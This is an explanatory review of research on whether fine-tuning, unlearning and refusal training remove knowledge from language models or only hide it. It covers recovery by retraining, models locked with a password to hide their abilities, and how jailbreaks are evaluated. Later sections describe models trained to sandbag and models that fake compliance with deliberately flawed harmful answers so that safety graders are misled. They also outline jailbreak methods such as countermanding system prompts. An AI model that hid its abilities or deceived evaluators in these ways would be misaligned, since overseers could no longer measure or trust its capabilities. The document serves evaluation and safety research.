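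They report a similar pattern for refusals. Fine-tuning the chat version of Llama 2 7B on ten examples cut its safety score on a set of harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and then fine-tuning it on ten refusals brought the score back to about 99%. They take this as a sign that the original safety training survived. But ten refusals might be enough to teach any capable model to refuse. Ruling this out would require a comparison with a model that never had safety training.

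Palit and colleagues suggest that the shift they found, which pushes all old facts toward the new answers at once, may be one form of lost task alignment. They looked for this shift in OLMo 2 1B by tracking facts the model had answered correctly before fine-tuning. When they trained the model on invented people with randomly chosen employers and cities, its recall of the old facts collapsed, recovered and then slowly eroded, as it had in their smaller models. Recall instead kept falling when they trained the model on real products and their manufacturers, even after it had learned every new fact.

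Most of the old facts that seemed permanently lost in the second result were recoverable. Palit and colleagues restored them by removing one direction from each weight update, while removing a random component of the same size made no difference. They suggest that the type of product helps predict the type of manufacturer, so the shared shift keeps helping with the new facts and training never reverses it. They acknowledge that the two sets of new facts also differ in other ways.

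### Recognizing a fact without producing it

In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied facts that a fine-tuned model can pick from a list but fails to produce. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on four-option medical exam questions. Afterward, its answers on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA exactly matched an accepted answer 44% of the time, down from 65%, while its scores on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU rose slightly.

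Those two benchmarks cover different facts, so Chen and colleagues also tested the same facts in both formats. Exact matches in free answers fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, but multiple-choice accuracy barely changed. The first token of the correct answer also stayed near the top of the model's ranking.

They then examined 300 questions that the base model had answered correctly and the fine-tuned model had not. They attributed 77.3% of these failures to the length or format of the answer. The other failures were wrong names, correct answers that the scoring rejected, and non-answers. A prompt with four examples recovered 90% of the 300 questions.

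Of the failures, 232 were of length or format, and the new prompt recovered 270 cases in total, so it recovered at least 38 of the other 68. Some of those may have been correct answers that the scoring had rejected, so the figures don't show how many wrong names the prompt fixed. Many of the failures are also better described as a scoring problem than as lost access to a fact. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the model starts with the right answer and then adds an unnecessary explanation, so the scoring counts the reply as wrong.

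Recall-Anchored Distillation (RAD) is a repair method used during fine-tuning. While the model learns the medical task, it also processes passages from a Wikipedia-style corpus, and training penalizes it when its next-token probabilities differ from the base model's. The table gives exact-match scores on TriviaQA.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with RAD |
|---|---|---|---|
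| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.0% | 44.0% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.0% | 23.3% | 23.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 30.6% | 1.0% | 9.0% |

RAD prevented 36% of the loss in Llama, 27% in the smaller Qwen model and only 4% in the larger one. When Chen and colleagues trained on the same passages in the ordinary way, Llama and the larger Qwen model did worse than they had without the passages, so the benefit comes from matching the base model's probabilities rather than from the extra text. The loss that remains with RAD is weak evidence that facts were erased, because a four-example prompt corrected most of the failures they had sampled after ordinary fine-tuning.

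### Why answer formats disagree

A multiple-choice question shows the model the correct answer, so it tests recognition, and lucky guesses raise the score. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, its accuracy is

k + (1 − k)/4

When k falls from 0.6 to 0.4, accuracy falls from 0.70 to 0.55, so a 20-point loss in k appears as a 15-point loss in accuracy. Fine-tuning also gave Chen and colleagues' models practice at four-option questions, which could have raised their multiple-choice scores enough to hide some loss of knowledge. Recognition was not preserved on every test. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, Qwen2.5 7B fell from 64.8% to 49.0%, a bigger drop than on trivia.

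Results can also differ between prompt formats in a model that nobody has compared with an earlier version. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it in at least one of two prompts built from the original passage, and as known only if the model passed all four questions about it. The model had eight attempts at each question and passed if it got more than half of the gradable ones right. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% when they didn't reason first.

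Part of this gap comes from the definitions. If a model has a 90% chance of passing any question, independently of the others, it passes at least one of two questions 99% of the time and all four only 66% of the time. That is a gap of 33 percentage points without any special difficulty in recall. Real questions about the same fact are not independent, so the effect should be smaller.

Calderon and colleagues' reversed questions are better evidence. A model may be able to name the club where Oasis played their first gig but not the band that played its first gig at that club. Models did worse on reversed questions when they had to produce the answer, but no worse when they could choose it from a list. If a fine-tuned model has such a gap, testing the base model in both formats would help show whether the gap existed before fine-tuning.

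### What a prompt can prove

*From Parameters to Prompts* (Gong, Huang and Liang, 2025) defines a fact as known to a model if the model produces it in at least one context that doesn't contain the answer, and unknown otherwise. One successful prompt is therefore enough to show that a model knows a fact, but failed prompts can't prove that it doesn't, however many are tried.

In their own experiment, they fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on facts it already knew and another on facts it didn't. On new questions of the same kind, the first copy scored 40% and the second 28%. Adding examples to the prompt shrank the gap from 12 points to 2, so the second copy had kept much more ability than the test without examples showed.

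Some losses may still be real. *CapTrack* (2026), an evaluation of forgetting, measures latent competence separately from a model's default behavior. After instruction fine-tuning in the legal domain, knowledge scores fell by 4.3% in Llama models and 11.3% in Gemma models, mostly because of drops in math and code, while Qwen models stayed stable. But math scores partly recovered after subsequent preference training, so even a measure designed to capture competence can record a skill as lost when it is only hidden.

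A successful prompt can also mislead, most obviously when it contains the answer. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical method in which a fine-tuned model answers a question, and its parent (the model before fine-tuning) reads that answer and writes the final reply. On AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems, the parents averaged 11.3% alone and 53.8% when given the fine-tuned models' answers, compared with 56.0% for the fine-tuned models themselves. This improvement does not show that the parents could already solve those problems.

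The same method can also make a model seem to regain a skill it may have lost. Tang and colleagues' fine-tuned models for estimating nutrition recognized requests unrelated to food only 22.6% of the time, compared with 98.8% for their parent models. The combined system scored 98.0%, but the parent model wrote the final replies, so this doesn't show whether the fine-tuned models still had the skill.

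When an investigator tries many prompts, a model may answer correctly by luck. A model that guesses at random among ten plausible answers has an 88% chance of being right at least once in 20 prompts (1 − 0.9²⁰). Calderon and colleagues greatly reduce this risk by requiring a majority of correct answers. The same model would have less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of getting at least five of eight attempts right. They also turned off reasoning when testing whether a fact was encoded, because a model that reasons first may work out an answer it never stored. Jailbreak prompts need a further check because they can make a model's answers less accurate.

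## Retraining as a test of what the weights still hold

A model's weights may still contain an answer that no prompt recovers. Retraining can recover such knowledge because it changes the weights, but it can also teach the model the same facts from scratch.

The speed of retraining sometimes shows whether it taught the model an ability again or recovered one the weights still held. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) cite a result by Łucki and colleagues (2024) on a model that had unlearned hazardous biology. The model answered 29.9% of the test questions correctly before fine-tuning, and 62.4% after fine-tuning on five examples that weren't part of the material it was meant to forget. The original model scored 64.4%. The test has nearly 1,300 questions, so the gain is about 400 correct answers, and five examples can't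 have taught that many.

Most cases are less lopsided, and Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that there is no reliable baseline for how many training steps would show that the information was there all along. A developer can also make a model slow to retrain without removing anything. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) evaluates unlearning by how long a model takes to relearn, and proposes a method that lengthens this delay.

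Comparing how fast a model relearns a skill with how fast a model that never had it learns it can show whether the first model's weights still hold the skill. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and an "oracle" of the same design on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's output probabilities in both languages, until the difference was close to zero. When they trained both models on Korean, the bilingual one improved much faster. A network that started from random weights and was trained to match the same outputs learned Korean at about the oracle's speed. Arithmetic models that had unlearned multiplication and division gave the same result. So a model can behave almost exactly like one that never learned a skill and still carry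 much of it in its weights.

But nobody has a copy of Llama 3 that was pretrained without text about computer security, and pretraining one for each test would cost far too much.

### Facts that do not give each other away

Deeb and Roger devised a test that doesn't need the control. They start with facts that the model knows and that nobody could guess from one another, and apply unlearning to all of them. In the next step, which they call retraining on T (RTT), they split the facts at random into two groups, T and V, fine-tune the unlearned model on T, and test it on V. For example, Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975 and Pac-Man came out in 1980, and knowing one date doesn't help in guessing the other. If a model retrained on the king's date can then answer the Pac-Man question, it must have had that answer before retraining.

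Retraining on T can uncover V because unlearning usually hides both in the same way, so undoing it for one tends to undo it for the other. Zheng and colleagues used the same reasoning when they retrained on half of their invented people. Deeb and Roger applied it to deliberate unlearning and to facts a model had learned in ordinary pretraining.

They also gave a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the weights after the original training, and U the unlearning process. The process has fully removed the answer if and only if

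I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information. In words, if the true year had been 1949 and the training data had reflected that, the weights after unlearning would not have been predictably different. The definition covers only facts that are practically impossible to guess. General knowledge is enough to rule out a founding date a million years ago, and no unlearning method should have to remove that.

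Measuring this directly would mean training models in worlds with different answers, so Deeb and Roger use accuracy on V as a stand-in. High accuracy guarantees that some information is present. For a question with four equally likely options, Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns an accuracy of p into a minimum number of bits:

I ≥ 2 − H(p) − (1 − p) log₂ 3

Here H(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. At 25% accuracy the minimum is zero, and at 60% it is about 0.4 of the 2 bits that a full answer contains. There is no matching maximum. An investigator who gets 25% may have used too weak a method, and for this reason Deeb and Roger define the best unlearning technique as the one that holds up against the best attack:

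U* = argmin over U of [ max over attacks of expected accuracy on V ]

### What came back in Llama 3 8B

Deeb and Roger ran the test on Meta's Llama 3 8B with four sets of facts.

| Dataset | Contents | Where the model learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Major events of the 20th century and their dates | Pretraining |
| MMLU | Exam questions, grouped into ten categories with little overlap | Pretraining |
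| WMDP-Deduped | Questions related to biological weapons and cyberattacks | Pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | Random names with random years of birth | Extra fine-tuning before the test |

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) breaks these down into about 1,270 on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. A model that answers them correctly has not shown that it could help anyone build a weapon. Deeb and Roger could not use the original set because many questions test a skill, such as working out what a program returns, or slightly reword other questions. They left out chemistry and filtered the remaining 3,260 questions, leaving only 785.

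Each dataset had five parts of 157 questions. Four parts, 628 facts in all, made up T, and the fifth was V. Before retraining, Deeb and Roger applied one of three unlearning methods to the whole dataset.

*Gradient difference* reverses ordinary training on the material to be forgotten and continues it on material to be kept. Its loss is

L = −L_forget + α L_retain

so the model lowers L by getting worse at the first and better at the second. The coefficient α sets the balance, and at zero the method becomes plain gradient ascent.

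*RMU*, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, works on hidden states. Li and colleagues introduced it alongside the benchmark. For each token of forbidden text it minimizes

‖h − c·u‖²

where h is the hidden state at a chosen layer, u is a fixed random direction and c is a scale. Later layers then receive something close to noise. A second term keeps the hidden states for harmless text near their original values.

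*Random incorrect answers* trains the model on falsehoods. For the question about Juan Carlos, it would train on statements that he became king in 1971, in 1973 and in 1978.

Deeb and Roger set the strength of each method so that accuracy on material to be kept fell by no more than 5%. They unlearned the facts as plain statements but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, since a method that removes a fact should remove it in every format. Their measure was

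recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after RTT / accuracy on V of the original model after RTT

The original model also goes through RTT, so the comparison allows for any general benefit of practicing on such questions.

For all three methods and all three sets of pretrained facts, the recovery rate was at least 88%. RMU and gradient difference had clearly lowered accuracy before the retraining, and random incorrect answers had lowered it less. Stronger unlearning made little difference. On the Years questions, Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on material the model was meant to retain fell to 25%, and retraining still recovered most of the dates. They also recovered most of the lost accuracy in a Zephyr 7B model that Li and colleagues had unlearned with RMU, so a poor implementation can't explain the result.

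Deeb and Roger averaged two runs with different choices of V, which gives an uncertainty of up to 5.5 percentage points, and they report the best of several training settings. Both effects are far too small to explain a recovery this large.

### Facts added by fine-tuning

The invented birthdays behaved differently. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and random incorrect answers came in below 35%.

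A recovery rate of 35% is closer to complete removal than it sounds. Deeb and Roger also retrained a model that had never seen the birthdays, and its best accuracy on V was 31.2%, a little above guessing. If the model that knew the birthdays scored around 98%, as one did in a related experiment, a 35% recovery rate corresponds to an accuracy of about 34%. The unlearned models would then be hard to tell apart from one that had never learned the facts.

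Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds facts through shallow changes that are easy to reverse, and they cite the counting experiments of Jain and colleagues. They tested only one dataset of fine-tuned facts. Even so, the contrast with pretrained knowledge is a problem for much unlearning research, because researchers find it convenient to teach a model invented facts and then unlearn them. A method that passes tests on invented facts may fail on knowledge from pretraining, which is what developers of safety measures care about.

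In an earlier version of the birthday dataset, a few names appeared twice with different birthdays, and retraining recovered the facts after all three methods. Deeb and Roger removed the duplicates after a reviewer asked about them, and most of the recovery for two of the methods disappeared. A judge should therefore look closely at the questions before trusting a recovery rate.

### Allowing for guesses

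With four options per question, a model that has lost everything still scores about 25%. The recovery rate counts those guesses as recovered knowledge. Subtracting chance from both accuracies corrects this:

corrected rate = (accuracy of unlearned model − 0.25) / (accuracy of original model − 0.25)

If each model has stored some share of the answers and picks at random on the rest, the corrected rate is the ratio of the two stored shares. In this invented example, the original model scores 60% after RTT.

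| Unlearned model after RTT | Recovery rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 42% | 0% |
| 35% | 58% | 29% |
| 53% | 88% | 80% |
| 60% | 100% | 100% |

In the top row, the model recovers none of the knowledge, but by the uncorrected figure two fifths of it survived. This distortion shrinks near full recovery, so Deeb and Roger's conclusion stands, though it matters much more for methods that do remove knowledge.

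*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with Llama 3.1 8B on the cybersecurity questions. The original model scored 57.6% before any retraining, so the ratios here only approximate a recovery rate. After RTT, a model unlearned with RMU scored 54.6%, which is 95% of the original score uncorrected and 91% corrected for guessing. A model unlearned with the best of the paper's own methods scored 31.6%. The uncorrected ratio of 55% would suggest that more than half the knowledge had come back, but the corrected ratio is 20%.

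Some researchers instead report a gap, which is accuracy after RTT minus accuracy before it. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) uses this measure, and Xiao and colleagues give it alongside the raw scores. The subtraction cancels out chance, but it also lets methods that forget little to begin with score well, since a method that did nothing would have a gap of about zero. One of Xiao and colleagues' models rose from 31.7% to 43.3%, a gap of 11.6 points, and another rose from 20.2% to 37.2%, a gap of 17 points. The model with the smaller gap answered more of the forbidden questions correctly after retraining.

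### When recovery fails, and when it misleads

Even a corrected rate of zero would not prove that the weights had lost the facts, because RTT depends on the facts in T and V being hidden in the same way. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, Deeb and Roger expect that retraining on T might leave the facts in V hidden.

In one test, researchers taught Llama a set of birthdays by training only the first half of its layers. They then froze those layers and trained the second half to suppress some birthdays and keep others. The facts had to survive because the weights that held them did not change, and the suppression had to be selective because both groups of birthdays looked alike. Accuracy fell to 35% on the suppressed birthdays and was 82% on the others. RTT quickly brought accuracy on the suppressed birthdays back to 83%.

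This result also strengthens the case that gradient difference had removed most of the birthdays in the main experiment. With the facts locked in place, the same method only hid them and RTT found them. When the method could alter every layer, RTT found very little. (The material to be kept also differed between the two experiments, so the comparison isn't exact.)

The staged method of Qian and colleagues comes closer to the case that RTT would miss. Suppose one inhibitor suppresses group A, and a later stage adds a second that suppresses both A and B. Retraining on B switches off the second inhibitor, but the first still suppresses A. Retraining on A switches off both, so B returns too. The result can therefore depend on which facts the investigator has. A random T would usually contain some facts from each group, so this is less of a problem for Deeb and Roger's design than for someone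 who has facts from only one group.

Other methods are designed to make fine-tuning harder. RepNoise (Rosati et al., 2024) adds noise to a model's representations of harmful material. Deeb and Roger ran RTT on a RepNoise model with a much wider range of training settings than usual, and reached the same accuracy as when they fine-tuned the original model. An investigator who tried only a few settings might well have reported that the information had been removed.

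The test can also err in the other direction, when T does teach something about V. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, on multiple-choice questions from TOFU, a benchmark about 200 invented authors. Phi-1.5 predates TOFU, so its original training data can't have included the answers, but its accuracy on other TOFU questions rose significantly. Feng and colleagues attribute this to spurious correlations in the benchmark, and the model may have learned what a correct option tends to look like. Anyone who ran the same test on an unlearned model would have mistaken part of this gain for recovered knowledge.

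Deeb and Roger could check for such leaks only with the birthdays. For pretrained facts they had to choose questions that seemed independent.

The result of a retraining test also depends on how answers are scored. Feng and colleagues retrained models that had unlearned WMDP's biology questions. Accuracy returned to about its original level when they compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but not when they compared the probabilities of the answers themselves, particularly for models that had unlearned through negative preference optimization, which treats the forbidden text as a dispreferred reply. Retraining may have restored the ability to pick the right letter more than the ability to state the facts. Deeb and Roger used multiple-choice questions for both retraining and testing, so anyone interested in free-form answers would need to measure those separately.

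### Models trained to hide an ability

RTT needs facts that are independent of each other. Deeb and Roger say that it can't test a skill such as coding, because practice on some programs helps with others. For skills, researchers can instead test how well retraining recovers an ability that a model is known to be hiding. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024).

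Researchers fine-tuned a capable model to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For coding, they used a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that imitated Pythia 1B without the password. Performance with the password shows how much ability is hidden without it. The researchers then retrained the model on prompts without the password and measured how much of that performance returned.

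On coding, math and written critiques of code, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, even though one worked solution can't teach a model to program. Training on 512 demonstrations worked little better than training on four. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a full solution. Demonstrations from one domain usually recovered performance in the others too, even when each domain had its own password.

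The failures are just as useful to a judge, since they show when retraining misses an ability that is certainly there:

- Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, recovered only part of the performance, however many the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens an Anthropic evaluation of Claude 3 that relied on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.
- Reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, recovered most of the coding ability but did badly on math. The locked model almost never produced a correct solution by chance, so there was little to reward.
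- Training on a domain that the password did not cover did little to unlock the domains it did.

Because the lock came from fine-tuning, it might be unusually easy to break. To check, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models to apply sequences of simple functions, and locked some of them from the start of training. These models took two to four times as much data to unlock, though the total was still small.

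Hiding that arises naturally could be harder to undo than a password lock. The researchers trained their models to do the task well before locking them, which may have kept the strong behavior easy to recover, and they didn't try to make the lock resist retraining. If a retraining method fails on a password-locked model, its failure on any other model is very little evidence that the model lacks the capability. Success on a locked model is weaker evidence that the method would work elsewhere.

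### Forgetting that retraining does not reverse

Later studies mostly agree with Deeb and Roger that unlearned knowledge comes back. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) retrained models on a tenth of the forgotten facts, and accuracy on the rest rose from 0% to above 60% in the worst case. Most of the models also recovered some facts after training on ordinary instructions unrelated to those facts. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes this kind of recovery to syntax.

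Training on unrelated data could restore an unlearned fact by moving the weights randomly until the fact reappears, or by reversing the changes that unlearning made. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) compared these explanations in networks small enough to inspect neuron by neuron. Nearly all of the weight movement was along the line of the original unlearning update, which supports the second explanation.

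In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) asked when forgetting stops being reversible. They classify forgetting by whether it is *catastrophic*, meaning the model also loses material it should have kept, and whether it is *reversible*, meaning brief retraining nearly restores its accuracy on the forgotten material. Ideally, it is neither. They set no numerical thresholds for either property.

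The table shows some of their results for Yi 6B, which unlearned scientific abstracts and computer code over many successive requests. Drift is the average distance that hidden states moved from their original positions, measured before retraining.

| Unlearning method | Retrained on | Drift | Forgotten material, before and after retraining | Material to keep, before and after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
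| None (original model) | – | 0 | 78.9% | 65.5% |
| Gradient ascent, low rate | forgotten material | 9.6 | 16.8%, 80.8% | 14.4%, 65.2% |
| Gradient ascent, medium rate | forgotten material | 11.5 | 9.1%, 80.0% | 6.2%, 65.0% |
| Gradient ascent, high rate | forgotten material | 133.2 | 0%, 2.1% | 0%, 1.8% |
| Selective updates | material to keep | 11.8 | 37.8%, 46.9% | 55.9%, 58.3% |
| Selective updates, higher rate | unrelated data | 26.0 | 27.8%, 31.5% | 51.4%, 53.5% |

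At the low and medium rates, the models looked ruined and then recovered completely. Xu and colleagues retrained them on the forgotten material, so they may have simply relearned it when they returned to 80%. Accuracy on the material they were meant to keep is better evidence, because the retraining did not include it. That accuracy rose from 6.2% to 65.0% at the medium rate, so most of the damage was suppression.

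The retrained models did slightly better on the forgotten material than the original model had. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by relearning can sharpen a model's features. A simpler explanation is that the retrained models had one more round of training on the text used in the test. Deeb and Roger control for this effect by retraining the original model as well.

At the high rate, retraining recovered nothing, and the model was useless for everything else too. Drift was more than ten times as large, and Xu and colleagues find that it predicts failure to recover when the retraining procedure is held fixed. That condition matters because the selective method in the fifth row had almost the same drift as gradient ascent at the medium rate, yet recovered only 9 points. This low recovery is weak evidence of removal, since Xu and colleagues kept the forgotten material out of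 the retraining, and in their main experiments a tenth of that material was enough to restore performance. They call this case "seemingly irreversible" and offer it as a sign that targeted erasure may be possible, but the selective method also lowered scores by 10 to 14 points on material the model should have kept.

A low score after retraining can thus come from a broken model, and Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, propose a way to detect this. They measure how sensitive the model's error is to each weight on three kinds of text: the material to forget, related material to keep, and general text. An update that changes these sensitivities on all three counts as globally destructive, and one that barely changes them on any counts as a no-op. In Llama 3.1 8B, RMU changed them by 7.1% on the hazardous material, 6.0% on related material and 0.2% on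 general text. They class this as partially localized, though the uncertainty ranges for the hazardous and related material overlap. The model's perplexity on the related text also rose about a hundredfold. Ataee and Triantafillou say that a large change in sensitivity does not prove removal, so their measure can complement RTT but not replace it.

The most promising low score after RTT is the one that Xiao and colleagues reached on the cybersecurity questions, because their best method barely hurt the model elsewhere. Its MMLU score slipped only from 65.1% to 64.7%. They had noticed that unlearning mostly moves hidden states along the few directions in which those states vary most, and that retraining easily reverses this. In their analysis, the share of the change along direction k that retraining undoes is about

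1 − exp(−c σₖ² t)

where σₖ² is the variance along that direction, t is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If retraining undoes 95% of the change along one direction, it undoes only about 3% along another with a hundredth of the variance. Their method therefore concentrates unlearning in the low-variance directions.

The formula describes how hard the change is to undo, not whether the facts are still in the weights. If the facts were still there but blocked by changes RTT can't reverse, the model would get the same score as one that had lost them. Xiao and colleagues argue that much longer retraining would not recover the facts either, because the signals along low-variance directions average out. If they are right, their models are much better protected against this attack, whether or not the knowledge is gone.

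## How much ability jailbroken models keep

A jailbreak is a change of prompt, so a correct answer obtained through one is evidence of a hidden ability, as it would be with any other prompt. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the model may never have been able to do better, or the jailbreak may have made the answer worse. Telling these apart requires measuring how good the answers are, which is difficult when the requests are harmful.

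### Why harmful answers are hard to grade

Few people have the expertise to judge whether instructions for a weapon would work. Researchers often use another language model as the judge, but it may be no better at the subject than the model it is grading. Even a perfectly accurate grade would be hard to interpret without a baseline, which is how well the same model would answer if it didn't refuse.

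Many early studies simply counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as a success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, showed how much this inflates the results. They hired five people to rate 1,361 replies, converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully jailbroken), and compared them with the scores of automatic graders. A grader that only searches for typical refusal phrases scored the replies 0.48 too high on average. Their own grader, a language model with a scoring guide, was off by only 0.01. Its score is

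score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A reply that complies but says nothing specific or convincing scores 0, the same as a refusal.

But a convincing answer can still be wrong. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) collected 154 replies that models had written to sound harmful but contain errors. The StrongREJECT grader labeled 95.5% of them successful jailbreaks. Wu and colleagues' own method, which looks up each step on the web and checks that the steps come in a workable order, still accepted 42.2%. Nobody had checked that each reply contained errors, so some of these judgments may have been right. Wu and colleagues also sampled replies that four public benchmarks count as successes. On three of the benchmarks, their method rejected between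 22.1% and 51.0% of the sampled replies. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) also separates incorrect and unhelpful replies from successful ones, and concludes that existing evaluations systematically overestimate success.

The 154 replies came from the data of *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), which had more than 80 models choose between refusing a harmful request, complying, and faking compliance with a flawed answer. OpenAI's GPT-5 almost never faked compliance, while some other models often did, and faking was more common in the larger and newer models of Google's Gemini family. One faked reply, from the reasoning model QwQ 32B, described how to make two chemicals that don't exist. Such replies misled all the popular graders in the study. Faking is another reason to treat a bad answer from a jailbroken model as weak evidence that the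 model couldn't have given a better one.

### Early evidence that jailbreaks lower quality

Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks make models less capable as well as more willing to comply. The two effects are hard to separate in a model that refuses, so they designed two experiments in which willingness couldn't vary.

In the first experiment, the researchers applied 37 jailbreaks to 313 forbidden requests and sent the resulting prompts to Dolphin, a version of the open model Mixtral trained to stop refusing. Dolphin answers such requests without a jailbreak, so any difference between jailbreaks had to come from the quality of its answers. In the second experiment, they applied the same jailbreaks to 171 harmless questions from the MMLU exam and gave them to OpenAI's GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that most often got replies out of safety-trained models tended to produce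 the worst answers.

The exam is stronger evidence than the Dolphin scores because its answers are known, while the Dolphin scores depend on a grader that can't reliably detect errors. But the exam has only 171 questions, which gives each score a margin of error of six or seven percentage points, so small differences between jailbreaks could be due to chance.

The loss also varied from request to request. Souly and colleagues took the best reply to each forbidden request from all the jailbreaks they had tried, and these replies scored an average of 0.95 to 0.99 on three safety-trained models. Choosing the highest of dozens of imperfect grades inflates these averages, but they suggest that some answers can be very good even when the average across jailbreaks is poor.

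### Making models refuse harmless questions

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the grading problem by making models refuse questions whose answers are easy to check. They did this in three ways:

- They gave the model a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation, telling it not to answer questions on a subject such as biology.
- They fine-tuned the model on thousands of examples in which it declines such questions.
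- They reworded math problems to trigger the safety training a model already had, for example by asking for the sum of one bomb and one bomb. They called this set EvilMath.

Odd wording might make a problem harder even for a willing model. UnicornMath, another version of the problems, controls for this by using harmless but equally unexpected subjects, such as mythical creatures.

The models were Meta's Llama 3.1 in three sizes (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters) and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was tested only on EvilMath. The questions included 1,000 on biosecurity from WMDP, 1,000 grade-school math problems from GSM8K, and competition problems from MATH, a harder set. The methods used to make the models refuse mostly worked. The 70-billion-parameter Llama refused 99.6% of the GSM8K problems under a system prompt and 95.5% after fine-tuning, and Claude refused 92.8% of EvilMath.

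Nikolić and colleagues then tried eight ways of getting past the refusals. These included countermanding the system prompt, filling the prompt with example dialogues, translating the question, and having a second language model rewrite the request. They also counted further fine-tuning as a jailbreak, though it changes the weights. For each method they computed

jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / baseline accuracy

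The jailbreak tax is the accuracy a jailbroken model has lost, as a share of its accuracy before it was made to refuse. If a model got 90% of the questions right before it was made to refuse and 72% after the jailbreak, the tax is (90 − 72) / 90 = 20%.

Jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions the model answered. This keeps the quality of the answers separate from how often the jailbreak works, but the two accuracies may then be measured on different questions. The method based on example dialogues got the 70-billion-parameter model to answer fewer than a fifth of the biosecurity questions under a system prompt. If those questions were easier than average, the measured tax would be too low.

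### From almost no loss to 92%

Jailbreaks reduced accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to 92%. Having a second language model rewrite the request usually did the most damage. Under a system prompt, this method reduced the 70-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy on GSM8K by 91%, from 93.9% to about 8%. On EvilMath, two methods of this kind got answers from Claude more than 99% of the time, but the jailbreaks lowered its accuracy by up to 26%.

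Jailbreak taxes on math and biology aren't directly comparable, because lucky guesses distort the tax much as they distort recovery rates. The 70-billion-parameter model's baseline on the four-option biosecurity questions was 79.2%, so if it lost all its ability and guessed at random, the tax would be only 68%. On math problems, where guessing almost never works, a complete loss would mean a tax of nearly 100%.

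The low taxes matter most for deciding whether an ability is hidden or removed, because no jailbreak could recover an ability that adding the refusals had destroyed. Overriding the system prompt restored the 70-billion-parameter model's answers with no loss of accuracy on either subject. Nikolić and colleagues conclude that adding the refusals had removed little or no ability, so the high taxes must come from the jailbreaks.

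The logic is sound, but a system prompt doesn't change the weights, so it could not have removed the ability. The fine-tuned models are the real test. For these, Nikolić and colleagues point to their second round of fine-tuning, which also had a low tax. That round used correct question-and-answer pairs and might have taught the model something, though a model that could already solve most grade-school problems probably didn't need to relearn them. The team had also trained the refusals in with a short run on a single subject. Commercial models go through longer and more varied safety training, so the result may not carry over to them.

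Some of the jailbroken models' mistakes look like slips rather than missing knowledge. In one problem, a worker's pay per shipment goes up several times, and the model must work out how much more he earns than a colleague over 20 shipments. With harmless wording, the model correctly answered 20 kilograms (he is paid in goods). It refused a version about drug trafficking that needed the same arithmetic, and after a jailbreak it answered 7 because it needlessly divided the shipments among the different pay rates. A single wrong answer could be chance, but the model's earlier correct answer suggests that it knew how to solve the problem.

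Unusual wording can lower a model's accuracy even without a jailbreak. The 405-billion-parameter Llama solved 95.1% of the GSM8K problems but only 52.0% of the reworded problems in UnicornMath. Because some of the reworded problems may have been faulty, Nikolić and colleagues kept an EvilMath problem only if the model could solve its UnicornMath counterpart.

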